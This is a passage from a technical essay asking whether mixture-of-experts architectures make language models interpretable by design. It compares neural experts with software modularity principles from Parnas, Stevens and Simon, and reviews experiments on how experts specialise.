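# Can architectural modularity make AI systems interpretable by design?

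## What would it mean for an AI system to be interpretable by design?

Interpretability research tries to explain how a trained AI model arrives at its outputs, in terms that a person can check. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, are hard to explain because nobody writes their internal rules. Engineers choose the layout of the neural network. Training then sets its parameters, billions of unlabeled numbers, through small adjustments that improve its predictions of text.

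Most interpretability researchers analyse networks that have already been trained. Interpretability by design instead means choosing an architecture so that training produces parts people can understand. Modularity is an obvious candidate, since engineers usually make sense of a complicated machine by taking it apart. Many current language models are already divided into parts. A mixture-of-experts model, for example, contains many small networks, called experts, and runs only a few of them on each word. Whether those parts make the model easier to understand depends on what they compute.

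### What a transformer layer computes

Nearly all large language models are transformers or close relatives. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a running vector for each token, a list of up to several thousand numbers. This running vector is the residual stream. Each layer updates it in two steps. First, attention moves information between tokens, so that the vector for "it" can pick up information about the noun that "it" stands for. Then a feed-forward network works on each token's vector separately. Neither step overwrites the vector. Each computes an update and adds it, as Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) set out in *The Expert Strikes Back*:

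new vector = old vector + attention update + feed-forward update

Because the updates are added together, a researcher can estimate how much each component contributed to a particular prediction. The estimate is approximate, since a final rescaling step is not simple addition. Each component also receives the updates from all earlier components through the shared vector.

In its simplest form the feed-forward network multiplies the vector x by a matrix, which gives a longer hidden vector. It sets the negative entries to zero and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original length:

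FFN(x) = W₂ · ReLU(W₁ · x)

The entries of the hidden vector are called neurons. Newer models use a variant in which one product scales another, but the term means the same thing. A dense model uses all of its parameters on every token.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

Models would be much easier to interpret if each neuron represented only one feature. A feature is a property of the input that a model represents, such as the text being in French or a bracket still being open. Models represent more features than they have dimensions, so features have to share neurons, which researchers call superposition.

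Suppose a network with two neurons has to represent three features: chess, cookery and genetics. It can store chess as (1, 0), cookery as (0, 1) and genetics as (0.7, 0.7). The first neuron then fires for both chess and genetics, so someone watching only that neuron cannot tell which is present. A later layer can separate them because it also receives the output of the second neuron, which is active for genetics but not for chess. The scheme fails on a text about chess players' favourite recipes, which produces (1, 1) and so looks like a strong case of genetics. But such texts are rare, so the network can fit three features into two neurons with little increase in its training error.

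The theory behind the example predicts that features which seldom occur together can share neurons with little interference, while features which often occur together tend to get directions at right angles to each other (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026, *RouterInterp*). A neuron that responds to several unrelated things is polysemantic, and one that responds to a single thing is monosemantic. On this account, polysemantic neurons use limited space efficiently, and there is no reason to expect larger training runs to remove them.

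### Analysis after training, and design before it

Probes are a standard tool for studying a model that has already been trained. A researcher collects the model's activations (the values of its internal vectors) on tokens that have some property and on tokens that lack it, then trains a small classifier to tell the two sets apart. If the classifier succeeds, the activations contain information about the property, but the model may not use it.

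A sparse autoencoder is more ambitious. It is a second network, trained on the activations of the first, that tries to undo superposition by spreading each activation vector x over a much longer list z in which few entries are active at once. In the version that Lasy and colleagues use,

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

Here W_enc and W_dec are learned matrices, b_pre and b_enc are learned offsets, and TopK keeps the few largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Training minimises the squared distance between x and its reconstruction x̂. In the chess example, a successful autoencoder would turn two neurons into three entries, one for each subject. The reconstruction is never exact, so the list of entries only approximates what the model computed. Training an autoencoder for every layer of a large model also takes a lot of compute.

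*Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, a survey by Gao, Meng and colleagues from the 2026 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, treats the gap between explanation and model as the basic weakness of analysis after training, because the explanation comes from an external tool that can be wrong about the model. Ablation, switching off a component to see what the model can no longer do, narrows the gap because it acts on the model itself. However, its results are very local and hard to combine into an account of the model's overall behaviour.

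In their survey, Gao and colleagues call a method intrinsic when its interpretable components are part of the computation that produces the output, so that changing one directly changes the output. The clearest example is a concept bottleneck model. It scores a list of named concepts and then computes its answer from those scores alone, so an edited score feeds directly into the answer. Some designs add a side channel that lets other information bypass the concepts, usually to recover lost accuracy. Gao and colleagues still count these designs as intrinsic, but the concepts then explain only part of the answer.

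This definition has two conditions, and one of them is nearly free. Every neuron in an ordinary dense model lies on the path of computation, and editing it can change the output. All the difficulty is in the word "interpretable". The survey groups the attempts to meet that condition into five families:

- functional transparency, where the operations have a plain mathematical meaning, as in a model that adds up one curve per input variable;
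- concept alignment, which includes the bottleneck models;
- representational decomposability, which keeps different factors in separate parts of the vector space;
- explicit modularisation, of which mixtures of experts are the main example;
- latent sparsity induction, which trains an otherwise standard network to use few connections or few active units.

All five constrain the network, which may make it perform worse. Designers of interpretable models long accepted this loss of performance and worked with small models. Gao and colleagues think that recent designs have reduced the loss, but they also report that most of the evidence comes from small or moderate scales. They warn that researchers often measure sparsity or modularity as a stand-in for interpretability, even though a sparse component can still lack any stable meaning for a person.

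### The mixture-of-experts layer

A mixture-of-experts layer, an idea that dates from 1991, replaces the feed-forward network of a transformer layer with N smaller or equal-sized ones, the experts. A learned function called the router gives each expert a score for the current token, and the layer runs only the k experts with the highest scores. The output is a weighted sum over those selected experts:

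y = Σ gᵢ(x) Eᵢ(x)

Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, and gᵢ(x) is the weight that the router assigns to it.

Take one token, four experts and k = 2, with router scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1. The softmax function turns scores into positive shares that sum to one, by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. The four shares are 0.644, 0.237, 0.087 and 0.032. The layer keeps the first two and drops the others. The remaining shares sum to only 0.881, so the layer divides each by that sum, which gives 0.731 and 0.269:

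y = 0.731 E₁(x) + 0.269 E₂(x)

Experts 3 and 4 perform no computation for this token. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (Li, 2026) gives the formula used here to renormalise the weights. Other models skip renormalisation and use 0.644 and 0.237 directly. *A Comprehensive Survey of Mixture-of-Experts* (Mu and Lin, 2025) describes designs that select experts before the softmax and others that select them after it.

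Each mixture-of-experts layer has its own router and experts, so a token gets a new selection of experts at every such layer. Selecting two of four experts allows six possible pairs. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B selects 8 of 128 experts in each of 48 layers, which allows about 1.4 trillion different sets in a single layer. Some models also have shared experts, which run on every token.

Training such a layer can go wrong in a characteristic way. A token trains only the experts that ran on it. An expert that happens to receive more tokens early on improves faster, earns higher scores and receives still more, until a few experts do nearly all the work and the others stay close to untrained. Engineers counter this with load balancing, most simply by adding a penalty to the training objective. Mu and Lin give the basic form:

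penalty = α · N · Σ fᵢ Qᵢ

The sum runs over all N experts. fᵢ is the fraction of tokens in a batch for which expert i has the highest score, Qᵢ is expert i's average softmax share over the batch, and α sets the strength of the penalty. If four experts are used equally, every f and every Q equals 1/4, and the penalty is α × 4 × 4 × 1/16 = α. If one expert takes every token with a share of 1, the penalty rises to 4α.

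This formula ignores what the tokens mean. A router that assigned tokens to experts in rotation, whatever their content, would satisfy it perfectly. The main training objective, predicting text, still rewards a useful division of labour, but the balancing term is there to keep all the experts trained and the processors that hold them busy. Li therefore warns that an even load is not evidence of useful specialisation.

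Efficiency is also the reason companies build these models. Adding experts increases what the model can store, while the computation per token depends mainly on how many experts run. Mixtral 8×7B, from the French company Mistral, runs 2 of 8 experts per layer and uses about 13 billion of its 47 billion parameters on each token. That is 28% rather than 25% because attention and some other components run for every token. Later models are much sparser. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, selects 16 of 896 experts.

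Most large models with published weights are now mixtures of experts. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*, a curated collection of model diagrams and fact sheets, lists 93 architectures dated between January and late November 2026, of which 71 are mixtures of experts and 22 are dense. The largest dense model has 33 billion parameters, while the largest mixtures have 2.8 trillion. These counts are only a rough indication of how common the design is, because the collection includes several derivatives of the same base models and mostly leaves out closed models. If experts turned out to be interpretable, the benefit would extend to many models that companies built for other reasons.

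### Separation, specialisation, independence and readability

People who call a system modular may mean any of four properties, and evidence for one is often treated as evidence for another.

| Property | Meaning | How to check it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separation | The architecture divides the parameters into distinct parts | Read the model's specification |
| Specialisation | The parts do different jobs | Compare when each part runs and what the model loses without it |
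| Independence | People can use, remove or change a part without upsetting the rest | Remove or replace the part and test everything else |
| Readability | A person can state what a part does and predict its behaviour from that statement | Write the statement, then test its predictions on new inputs |

A restaurant kitchen shows how each property can hold without the next. If every cook has a separate stove and knives but takes whatever order comes up, the stations are separate but nobody specialises. If one cook makes sauces and another works the grill, they specialise, but they may not be independent. When the grill cook has learned to go easy on the salt because the sauce is salty, a new sauce cook will spoil the steak. The dessert cook is independent, because every other dish comes out as usual on that cook's day off. But this cook improvises from whatever is in the fridge, so the station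 is unreadable, in the sense that no one can tell a customer what dessert will arrive.

A mixture-of-experts layer guarantees only partial separation. The experts have separate feed-forward parameters, but attention runs on every token, and all experts read from and add to the same residual stream.

Specialisation may not follow the borders between experts. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ranked the neurons of six models by their contribution on texts from different domains, such as medicine and code. The top 6.25% of neurons overlapped by 58–74% between two samples of the same domain, but by only 15–24% between different domains. So the models contain groups of neurons specialised for different domains, but each group was spread over experts that also served other domains. The mismatch is far from total, because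 some experts held much more than their share of a domain's neurons.

Routing means that independence is not automatic either. Deleting expert 2 from the worked example makes the layer select expert 3, which would not otherwise have run on this token. Expert 1's weight rises to 0.881, and expert 3 gets the remaining 0.119. Later layers then receive a vector unlike the one they received in training. How much harm this does has to be measured, and losing one expert may barely affect a model with hundreds.

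On readability, Lasy and colleagues argue that an expert typically specialises in several narrow, largely unrelated features, much as a single neuron does under superposition. Such an expert has a distinct function, but no single topic describes it, so a person would need a list of these features to predict when the expert will run.

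## What makes software modules understandable, and do neural experts share it?

Dividing a program into parts does not by itself make it understandable. Parnas (1972), in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, pointed out that the programs people most often cited as problem cases were already highly modular. He argued that the benefits of modularity depend on where the designer draws the boundaries between modules.

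### Parnas's keyword index

The paper's example is a program that builds a keyword index. It takes a list of lines, such as titles, and makes every "circular shift" of each line by repeatedly moving the first word to the end. The title "history of salt" yields two further lines, "of salt history" and "salt history of". The program prints all the lines in alphabetical order, so a reader can look up a title under any of its words.

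Most programmers of the time would have divided this program by steps, in effect turning each box of a flowchart into a module. One module reads the lines into memory, others make the shifts, sort them and print them, and a master module calls the rest in order. These modules work directly on tables in memory, so each depends on the exact layout of those tables.

Parnas's alternative has modules with similar names but different boundaries. A line-storage module holds the text, and other modules reach it only by calling functions such as CHAR(r, w, c), which returns character c of word w in line r, so nothing outside the module depends on how the characters are stored. The shifting module offers a similar function that behaves as if a full list of shifted lines existed, whether or not the module builds one.

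Parnas then listed five design decisions that someone might later want to change, and worked out which modules each change would affect:

| Decision that might change | Flowchart design | Parnas's design |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Format of the input | Input module | Input module |
| Keeping all lines in memory | Every module | Line storage |
| Packing four characters into each memory word | Every module | Line storage |
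| Indexing the shifts instead of storing them in full | Shifting, sorting and output | Shifting |
| Sorting the whole list once, in advance | Sorting and output | Sorting |

The better design uses information hiding. The designer lists the decisions that are difficult or likely to change, and gives each module one of them to hide from the rest. This also helps readers. In the flowchart design, a reader has to know something about input, shifting and sorting to understand the output module, because parts of the tables make sense only in light of those steps. Parnas thought the information-hiding design avoided this problem, but he called that a subjective judgement and did not measure how well people understood either program.

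Parnas also remarked that the two programs could be identical as machine code. The module boundaries exist in the source code that programmers read and edit, and may leave no trace in the running program. A trained neural network exists only in the form that runs. Nobody wrote source code assigning each expert a job, so an expert need not contain anything like a design decision, even though the borders between experts are easy to see.

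### Coupling and cohesion

Two years later, Stevens, Myers and Constantine (1974), in *Structured design*, offered terms for comparing ways to divide a program. They were apparently unaware of Parnas's work, according to *What You See Is What It Does* (2025), a paper on legible software. One of their terms, coupling, is the strength of the association that a connection creates between two modules. Coupling rises when the connection is complicated, reaches inside a module instead of addressing the module as a whole, or carries control signals as well as data.

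Shared memory is an especially harmful form of coupling. If M modules share N items in memory, each item links every module to every other, even if their functions are unrelated. This creates N · M · (M − 1) paths along which a change or an error can spread. Three modules that share 25 variables have 25 × 3 × 2 = 150 such paths.

Cohesion describes how strongly the contents of one module belong together. Stevens and colleagues ranked it in six grades:

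- coincidental, where the contents have no meaningful relation;
- logical, where they do the same general sort of thing, such as all input and output;
- temporal, where they also run at the same time;
- communicational, where they use the same data;
- sequential, where one element's output is the next one's input;
- functional, where everything serves a single job, such as computing a square root.

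Their test is to write one sentence describing what the module does. If the sentence needs a comma or a second verb, the module probably has more than one function. They also warn that splitting up an existing program can produce coincidental cohesion.

*Modularizing while Training* (2023) adapts cohesion and coupling to networks that classify inputs. A module's cohesion is the overlap between the sets of weights that the network uses for different examples of one class, and coupling is the overlap between the sets for different classes. A program can compute both measures, but a module could score perfectly on both and still recognise its class by a method that nobody can describe.

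### Simon's watchmakers and nearly decomposable systems

A decade before Parnas, the social scientist Herbert Simon asked in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) why so many complex systems consist of parts within parts. He imagined two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches have 1,000 parts each. Tempus's unfinished watch falls apart whenever a phone call interrupts him. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten larger units into a watch. This takes 100 + 10 + 1 = 111 assemblies, but an interruption destroys only the unit he is working on.

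Suppose there is a 1% chance of an interruption each time a watchmaker adds a part. Tempus then finishes a watch in only about 44 of every million attempts, while Hora finishes a ten-part unit nine times out of ten. Simon estimated that Tempus needs about 4,000 times as long per watch. (That was a rough calculation. An exact count of the parts each of them has to add gives about 2.3 million against 1,170, so the ratio is nearer 2,000.)

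The parable explains why systems with stable intermediate pieces form faster, and so why they are common in nature. It gives little reason to expect such pieces in a neural network, because training adjusts the parameters together and engineers can resume an interrupted run from its last saved copy.

Simon calls a system nearly decomposable if the interactions within its parts are strong and those between parts are weak but not negligible. Each part behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and in the long run depends only on their aggregate behavior.

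Simon's example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls and well-insulated rooms, each divided into cubicles by thin partitions. If temperatures start out uneven, after some hours all the cubicles in a room have nearly the same temperature, although the rooms still differ. From then on, one thermometer per room is enough to track temperatures throughout the building. Let rᵢⱼ be the rate at which heat flows between cubicles i and j per degree of difference. Every large rᵢⱼ is between cubicles in the same room, and the rest are below some small number ε. Simon added that complex systems without such a structure may largely escape our understanding, because tracing their interactions would exceed our memory and computing power.

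### An expert judged as a module

These works imply four conditions for understanding one module without reading the others: its interface is narrow, a contract states what it returns for which inputs, no other part relies on its internals, and it depends on few other parts, or only weakly on many.

Parnas's line-storage module does well on all four. Its function CHAR takes three whole numbers and returns one character, whereas an expert takes a token's entire residual stream, often thousands of numbers, and returns an update of the same length. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) shows how this shared channel links even distant layers. We can multiply the matrix through which an earlier layer writes to the stream by the one through which a later layer reads from it. The product shows how much of the earlier layer's output the later layer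 picks up.

However, a component may use only a small part of a wide channel. Elhage and colleagues note that attention heads (the parallel units of an attention layer) often work with only 64 or 128 dimensions each, and can write to completely separate sets of directions without interacting. If experts divided up the stream in a similar way, each would have a fairly narrow interface in practice.

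In *Beyond Geometric Complementarity*, Tian, Xu and Li (2026) looked for a division of this kind among the experts' inputs in six models. For each expert, they found the 128 main directions in which the vectors routed to it vary. They then divided the difference between experts by the variation within a single expert's inputs. A ratio well above one would have meant that experts work in separate directions. The ratios ran from 0.78 to 1.06, so the experts' inputs overlap heavily. Routing was still selective, in that the chosen experts fitted their tokens better than comparable alternatives in all 18 layers tested.

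Neural experts do not meet the condition about contracts at all. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) gives the general form of a specification as a statement that, for any input x, the network produces an output with some stated property. Training does not provide such a statement for an expert. The main objective scores the predictions of the whole model, so training can settle on any division of labour that leads to good predictions.

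Experts also usually fail the one-sentence test. Zhou and colleagues found that experts typically served several domains, so an accurate sentence describing an expert would need at least one "and". The neurons were still grouped in a more orderly way than coincidental cohesion would produce. For a given domain, 13–23% of experts had more than their share of its neurons, and these experts held 66–83% of the neurons that ranked highly for that domain alone.

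A neural expert's internals are hidden from the other experts in the literal sense that no expert has access to another's parameters. But Parnas wanted to hide a module's internals from the people who write the other modules, because programmers come to rely on whatever they know. In a neural network, training takes the place of those programmers, and nothing in the network is hidden from it. It adjusts each part in response to what the other parts actually output, including any quirks. Parnas's own design revealed slightly too much. It fixed the order in which the shifting module returned its lines, which the other modules didn't need, and this ruled out some simpler versions of the program. Similarly, later layers in a network can come to depend on any regularity in an expert's output.

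The residual stream creates dependencies between experts, much like the shared memory that Stevens and colleagues warned about. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 48 layers of 128 experts each, or 6,144 experts in total. Because information passes only from earlier layers to later ones, there are about 18.5 million pairs in which one expert could affect the other, and every number in the stream is a separate path between them. An expert can also control which experts run next, because its update changes the vector that later routers score. The experts in a layer also share one attention layer.

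By Simon's criterion, the strength of these links matters more than their number, and most of the 18.5 million may be negligible. Simon also allowed for exceptions. He recognized that consumption has strong links to most other parts of an economy, but still considered the rest of the system nearly decomposable. Attention could be a similar exception if the experts themselves interacted weakly.

### Why the sum matters

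Experts that run on the same token do interact in one unavoidable way, because the layer adds their outputs. In the earlier example, y = 0.731 E₁ + 0.269 E₂, so adding a vector v to E₁ and subtracting 2.72v from E₂ leaves y the same (up to rounding). The prediction depends only on y, so the training loss on this token is the same for both versions of the experts. The changes no longer cancel when expert 1 runs with a different partner or at a different weight. Frequent changes of partner therefore push each expert towards a consistent contribution of its own.

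Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Sparse Routing Help?*, studied a related problem in statistical theory, using a simplified mixture with Gaussian noise. They asked how well one can recover the individual experts from data on inputs and outcomes. The error of the whole mixture shrinks at the same rate however similar the experts are. For individual experts, the guaranteed accuracy worsens by a factor of

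Δ^−(2K−2)

where Δ is the difference between the two most similar experts and K is the number active at once. Halving Δ makes the error bound 4 times larger with two active experts, and 16,384 times larger with eight. With one active expert the factor disappears, and the data reveal the selected function directly.

These are upper bounds, so the true difficulty may be smaller. A researcher who has a model's weights can also compute each expert's output exactly instead of inferring it from data. The result is still relevant because two models could predict almost equally well while containing quite different experts, so good predictions do not show that training has found one natural set of parts.

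Tian and colleagues tested trained language models more directly. They ranked each token's experts by router score and measured how much of the token's vector each expert covered beyond what the higher-scoring ones already had. They made 39 comparisons in three models, across layers and positions in the ranking. In all 39, the selected expert covered more than the strongest unselected one, and its lead was smaller alongside its actual partners than when other experts were substituted for them.

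So the selected experts overlap, and what one adds depends on which others run. The measure captures only linear directions in the input, and this overlap did not make experts redundant. Adding the lower-ranked experts improved next-token prediction in 24 of 39 cases, and the other 15 were inconclusive.

### 1.43 trillion sets of experts

If an expert's contribution depends on its partners, the number of possible partners matters. Qwen3-30B-A3B has no shared experts, so the earlier figure of about 1.4 trillion sets per layer has an exact value:

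(128 × 127 × … × 121) / (8 × 7 × … × 1) = 1,429,702,652,400

*Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) reports that the model's developers trained it on about 36 trillion tokens. If routing had spread those tokens evenly over the possible sets of experts, each set would have run about 25 times in a given layer. Real routing is much less even, so some sets recur often and many never occur. Across all 48 layers, the number of possible routes has 584 digits.

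Large counts like this are harmless when contracts hold. A software library of 128 functions also allows 1.43 trillion choices of eight, but programmers do not study each choice because every function does the same job whatever else the program calls. If each expert's contribution likewise kept its meaning in any combination, 128 descriptions per layer would be enough. A researcher would have to examine 8,128 pairs if that meaning depended on one other expert at a time, or 341,376 triples if it depended on two.

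Training can also restrict the combinations of experts. *EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) limits all the tokens in a document to a shared pool of experts. With a pool of 32 out of 128, the number of possible sets of eight within that document falls to about 10.5 million. Pools differ between documents, so the total across all text stays large, but the same experts run together more often. Small groups of experts can then handle a domain largely without the others.

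### Could experiments supply the missing contracts?

Physiologists learned what the kidney does by experiment, without a specification, and researchers might learn what neural experts do in the same way. Researchers already derive contracts for some neural networks after training. *Inferring Data Preconditions from Deep Learning Models for Trustworthy Prediction in Deployment* (2024) derives conditions on the input data under which a model's predictions should be trusted, and describes earlier work that turned properties of a network's inputs and layers into formal contracts.

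*Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems* (2024) gives example contracts for a small network that picks the bitrate of a video stream. In one, when the buffer size is between 0.4 and 0.54 and the last three download times are within certain ranges, the network picks 300, 750, 1850, 2850 or 4300. The only other bitrate in the examples is 1200, so this contract is exact but rules out very little. Its inputs do at least have names. An expert's input is a long vector of unlabeled numbers, so a condition on the 517th would not help anyone understand what the expert does.

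Plain-language descriptions are easier to use, though less exact. Herbst and colleagues automatically generated such descriptions for experts, then checked whether an expert ranked highly on prompts designed for it, using prompts designed for other experts as a control. A wrong description can fail this test. But the test mostly covers when an expert is active, and a contract also has to cover what the expert's update does.

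Good evidence that an expert has a contract would be a description, written from one body of text, that predicts the expert's behavior on other kinds of text. The description would have to predict both when the expert runs and how its update changes the model's output, including when it runs alongside other experts it rarely runs with.

Parnas's reason for wanting modules suggests a harder test. Researchers could replace the expert with a different function that fits the written description, leave every other parameter unchanged, and see whether the model behaves as before. If it does not, some other part of the model relied on something the description omits. Researchers would also need to put the same effort into describing arbitrary groups of neurons of equal size in a dense model. If those descriptions worked equally well, the success could not be attributed to the borders between experts.

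## Do networks built from separate modules divide a task sensibly on their own?

An expert can be described both briefly and accurately only if it has learned a coherent role. The router and the experts start from random parameters and learn at the same time, so training is not guaranteed to divide the work sensibly. This is hard to check in language models because nobody knows the ideal way to divide up human writing. Small networks are more informative, especially on tasks designed to have a known best division.

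### Cooperation and competition between experts

When one network learns several subtasks, training on one tends to disturb what the network has learned about the others. This interference slows learning and makes the network worse on new cases. In *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts*, Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues (1991) introduced the mixture of experts to solve this problem. Their system has several small expert networks and a gate that gives expert i a share pᵢ of each case, with the shares summing to one. If each training case changes mainly one expert, the others keep what they have learned.

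Whether that happens depends on how the designer measures error. Earlier systems of this kind blended the experts' outputs and measured the error of the blend. Jacobs and colleagues compared this with two alternatives. For a target d and expert outputs oᵢ, the three error functions are:

- blend error: (d − Σ pᵢoᵢ)²
- average error: Σ pᵢ(d − oᵢ)²
- mixture error: −log Σ pᵢ exp(−½(d − oᵢ)²)

Take one training case with a target of 1, two experts that output 0.8 and 0, and a gate that gives each a share of 0.5. Training changes each output in proportion to the slope of the error. The slopes therefore show how hard each error function pushes each expert upwards:

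| Error function | Push on the expert at 0.8 | Push on the expert at 0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blend | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Average | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Mixture | 0.12 | 0.38 |

The blended output is 0.4, which is 0.6 too low. This error pushes both experts' outputs up equally, although one is only 0.2 too low. If the shares stay equal, the outputs rise until they average 1, at 1.4 and 0.6. The blended output is then correct even though both experts are wrong. Jacobs and colleagues call this cooperation. Each expert learns to cancel the error left by the others, so a change in one expert changes the error that all the others have to cancel.

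The average error compares each expert with the target separately, so both outputs move towards 1. It also makes the experts compete, because the gate raises the share of any expert whose error is below the weighted average. The squared errors here are 0.04 and 1, with an average of 0.52, so the better expert gains share and the other learns less and less from cases like this one. This function has a weakness early in training. While the shares are still equal, the expert with the largest error changes fastest, so it adapts to cases that another expert already handles better.

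The mixture error is meant to fix this. It treats the gate as picking one expert at random, with probabilities pᵢ, and each expert's output as the centre of a bell curve. The error is the negative log of the probability that this process would produce the target (leaving out a constant). Its slopes contain a new quantity, the responsibility of expert i for the case:

hᵢ = pᵢ exp(−½(d − oᵢ)²) / Σ pⱼ exp(−½(d − oⱼ)²)

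The exponential is 0.980 for the output of 0.8 and 0.607 for the output of 0. With equal shares of 0.5, the responsibilities are 0.980/1.587 = 0.62 and 0.607/1.587 = 0.38. Training moves the gate's shares towards these values and scales each expert's correction by its responsibility.

In this example the worse expert still gets the larger push, because its error is five times as large. When both experts are far from the target, the better one gets the larger push. If their errors are 2 and 4, the responsibilities are 0.998 and 0.002, and the better expert gets about 200 times the push of the other. Under the average error, the worse expert would get twice the push of the better one.

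Responsibilities depend on the target, which is missing when the system runs on new data. *Mixtures of Experts*, Hinton's lecture notes, contrasts dividing cases by their inputs alone with dividing them by the relationship between inputs and outputs. The mixture error divides them the second way, by grouping cases that the same expert predicts well. The gate then has to learn to recognise each group from its inputs.

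### What the first experts learned

Jacobs and colleagues tested the design on four vowels from 75 speakers. They described each recording by its first and second formants, which are resonant frequencies of the vocal tract. The vowels form two overlapping pairs, [i] with [ɪ] (as in "heed" and "hid") and [a] with [æ]. Each expert could separate vowels only by a single straight line on a chart of the two formants. The researchers compared mixtures of 4 or 8 experts with single networks that had 6 or 12 hidden neurons and roughly as many parameters.

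The systems all trained on recordings from 50 speakers until they reached the same error, and all correctly classified 90% of the recordings from the other 25. The mixtures needed about 1,100 passes through the training data, while the single networks needed between 2,200 and 2,450.

The experts divided the task by vowel pair. In a typical run with eight experts, one separated [i] from [ɪ], and two others shared the slightly curved border between [a] and [æ], which two straight lines fit better than one. The other five had shares of almost zero. Every run ended up using only two or three experts. At first, all the experts moved towards the same compromise line, until small differences in the errors they received led them to specialise.

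The experts specialised successfully, and a person can see on a chart what each one does. But much of this readability comes from the setting, because anyone can plot a straight line on a chart of two named quantities, whatever part of the system computes it.

### The gate's input shapes the division

A follow-up with ten vowels gave a less tidy result. Nowlan and Hinton (1991), in *Evaluation of Adaptive Mixtures of Competing Experts*, varied the information the gate received. When the gate and the experts both received only the formants, the system grouped recordings by tongue position. In every run, one expert handled all four front vowels. The back vowels also tended to stay together, but several experts shared them, and not always in the same way.

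In another version, the experts received the formants and the gate received only a code for the speaker's identity. The gate could not divide cases by vowel because it had no information about the sound, and the codes did not indicate the speakers' age or sex. The system still grouped speakers roughly into men, women and children. In a typical run, the gate assigned 84% of the men to one expert and 87% of the children to another. The women were more scattered, with 43% assigned to a third expert, 29% to the expert that had most of the children, and 18% to the one that had most of the men.

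The error rate on the training data fell from 13.9% with the formants-only gate to 4.6% with speaker identity. Single networks given the same information had error rates of 21.8% and 6.2%, respectively. Both divisions make sense to a person, so the vowel task has no single natural set of parts for training to find. The designers chose between the two divisions, perhaps without meaning to, when they chose the gate's input.

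Nowlan and Hinton also chose how strong the competition would be. They set the width of the bell curve to 0.25, whereas the formula above uses a width of 1. In the worked example, this would change the responsibilities from 0.62 and 0.38 to 0.9995 and 0.0005.

In *Hierarchies of adaptive experts*, Jordan and Jacobs nested the design. A top gate divides cases between clusters, and each cluster has its own gate and experts. Experts in one cluster learn similar things at first and diverge later, so the system tends to find coarse distinctions before fine ones. They trained two clusters of two experts on 200 descriptions of leaves that did not include the species. Each expert consistently ended up with one species, with maple and oak in one cluster and poplar and birch in the other. The task was favourable because there were exactly as many experts as species. On two harder tasks, restoring images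 of faces and predicting the motion of a robot arm, the paper reports only error rates, which were about the same as a single network's.

### Training can miss a better division

Later experiments on images went worse. *Improving Expert Specialization in Mixture of Experts* (Krishnamurthy, Watkins and Gärtner, 2023) trained five experts and a gate on the ten handwritten digits, but the gate used only three of the experts. The paper then tried six experts on a mixture of six digits and six types of clothing and footwear, and one expert ended up handling both digits and clothes.

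Krishnamurthy and colleagues tested whether the gate had found a division that works well but looks odd to people. They trained five new experts, each on one pair of digits, froze them, and trained a gate to choose among them. The gate learned to pick the right expert. They then froze this gate and trained another set of experts with it. The test error was 8%, compared with 12% for experts trained the same way with a gate that had found its own division. On the mixture of digits and clothes, the errors were 10% and 15%.

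A better division existed and the gate could represent it, but joint training did not find it. Krishnamurthy and colleagues think the gate settles on a poor division early and then reinforces it, because experts improve only on the cases they receive. The better division was not especially meaningful, though, since it paired 0 with 7 and 2 with 4, for example. The gain seems to come from a clean and even split, which gives little reason to think that training favours categories people would recognise.

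They measured the error of the blended output and describe this as the original method, although the 1991 paper argued against it. (With class probabilities the difference can disappear. If the error is the negative log of the blended probability of the right class, it is already a mixture error.)

Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, removed any doubt about the right division by generating the data themselves. In their simplest task, each case consists of two random numbers, x₁ and x₂, and the label c of a rule. The answer is

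y = α_c x₁ + β_c x₂

where each rule has its own α and β. The network has as many modules as there are rules, from 2 to 32, and should give each rule its own module. As the label is part of the input, the gate only has to copy it. Versions for attention and recurrent networks follow the same pattern. Across all settings, Mittal and colleagues trained about 20,000 models of four kinds:

- a single network without modules;
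- modules whose gating depends on the whole input;
- modules with a gate that receives only the rule label;
- modules with a gate fixed in advance to the correct division.

They measured collapse, the neglect of some modules, separately from specialisation. Suppose there are four equally common rules, and two modules handle one rule each, a third handles two, and a fourth handles none. One collapse score is 1 − R · min p(m), where R is the number of rules and p(m) is how often module m is active. Here it equals 1, the worst value, because one module is never active. A specialisation score measures how well the active module predicts the rule. It is 1 − I/log R, where I is the mutual information between module and rule, and 0 is perfect. Here I is 1.5 bits out of a possible 2, so the score is 0.25. Choosing modules at random gives no collapse but the worst possible specialisation.

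The models with the correct division built in usually performed best, most clearly when there were many rules. The models that learned their own gating generally beat the single network, but often by a small margin. They underused some modules and mixed rules within others, and both problems grew with the number of rules. Giving the gate nothing but the rule label helped only slightly.

Any of the modular networks could have represented the perfect division, but training failed to find it. However, Mittal and colleagues blended the modules' outputs, used no load balancing and did not tune the training settings. They left selecting modules outright, instead of blending them, for later work. Their results therefore support the 1991 argument against blending but do not test the remedy that Jacobs and colleagues proposed. *On the Specialization of Neural Modules*, a theoretical study of linear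 modules, also finds that a modular design ensures that modules can be combined, but that whether they specialise depends on training.

### Two modules that need to share one bit

The way modules are wired together can also divide a task between them, without a gate. In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Béna and Goodman (2025) gave each of two modules, both small recurrent networks, a picture of a digit. The system had to report one of the two digits, and which one depended on whether they had the same parity (both odd or both even). In an ideal solution, each module recognises its own digit and sends the other only a single bit, indicating whether that digit is odd or even.

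The modules had 25 neurons each, so there were 625 possible connections in each direction between them. Béna and Goodman varied the fraction p of these connections that existed, and measured structural separation with a standard score:

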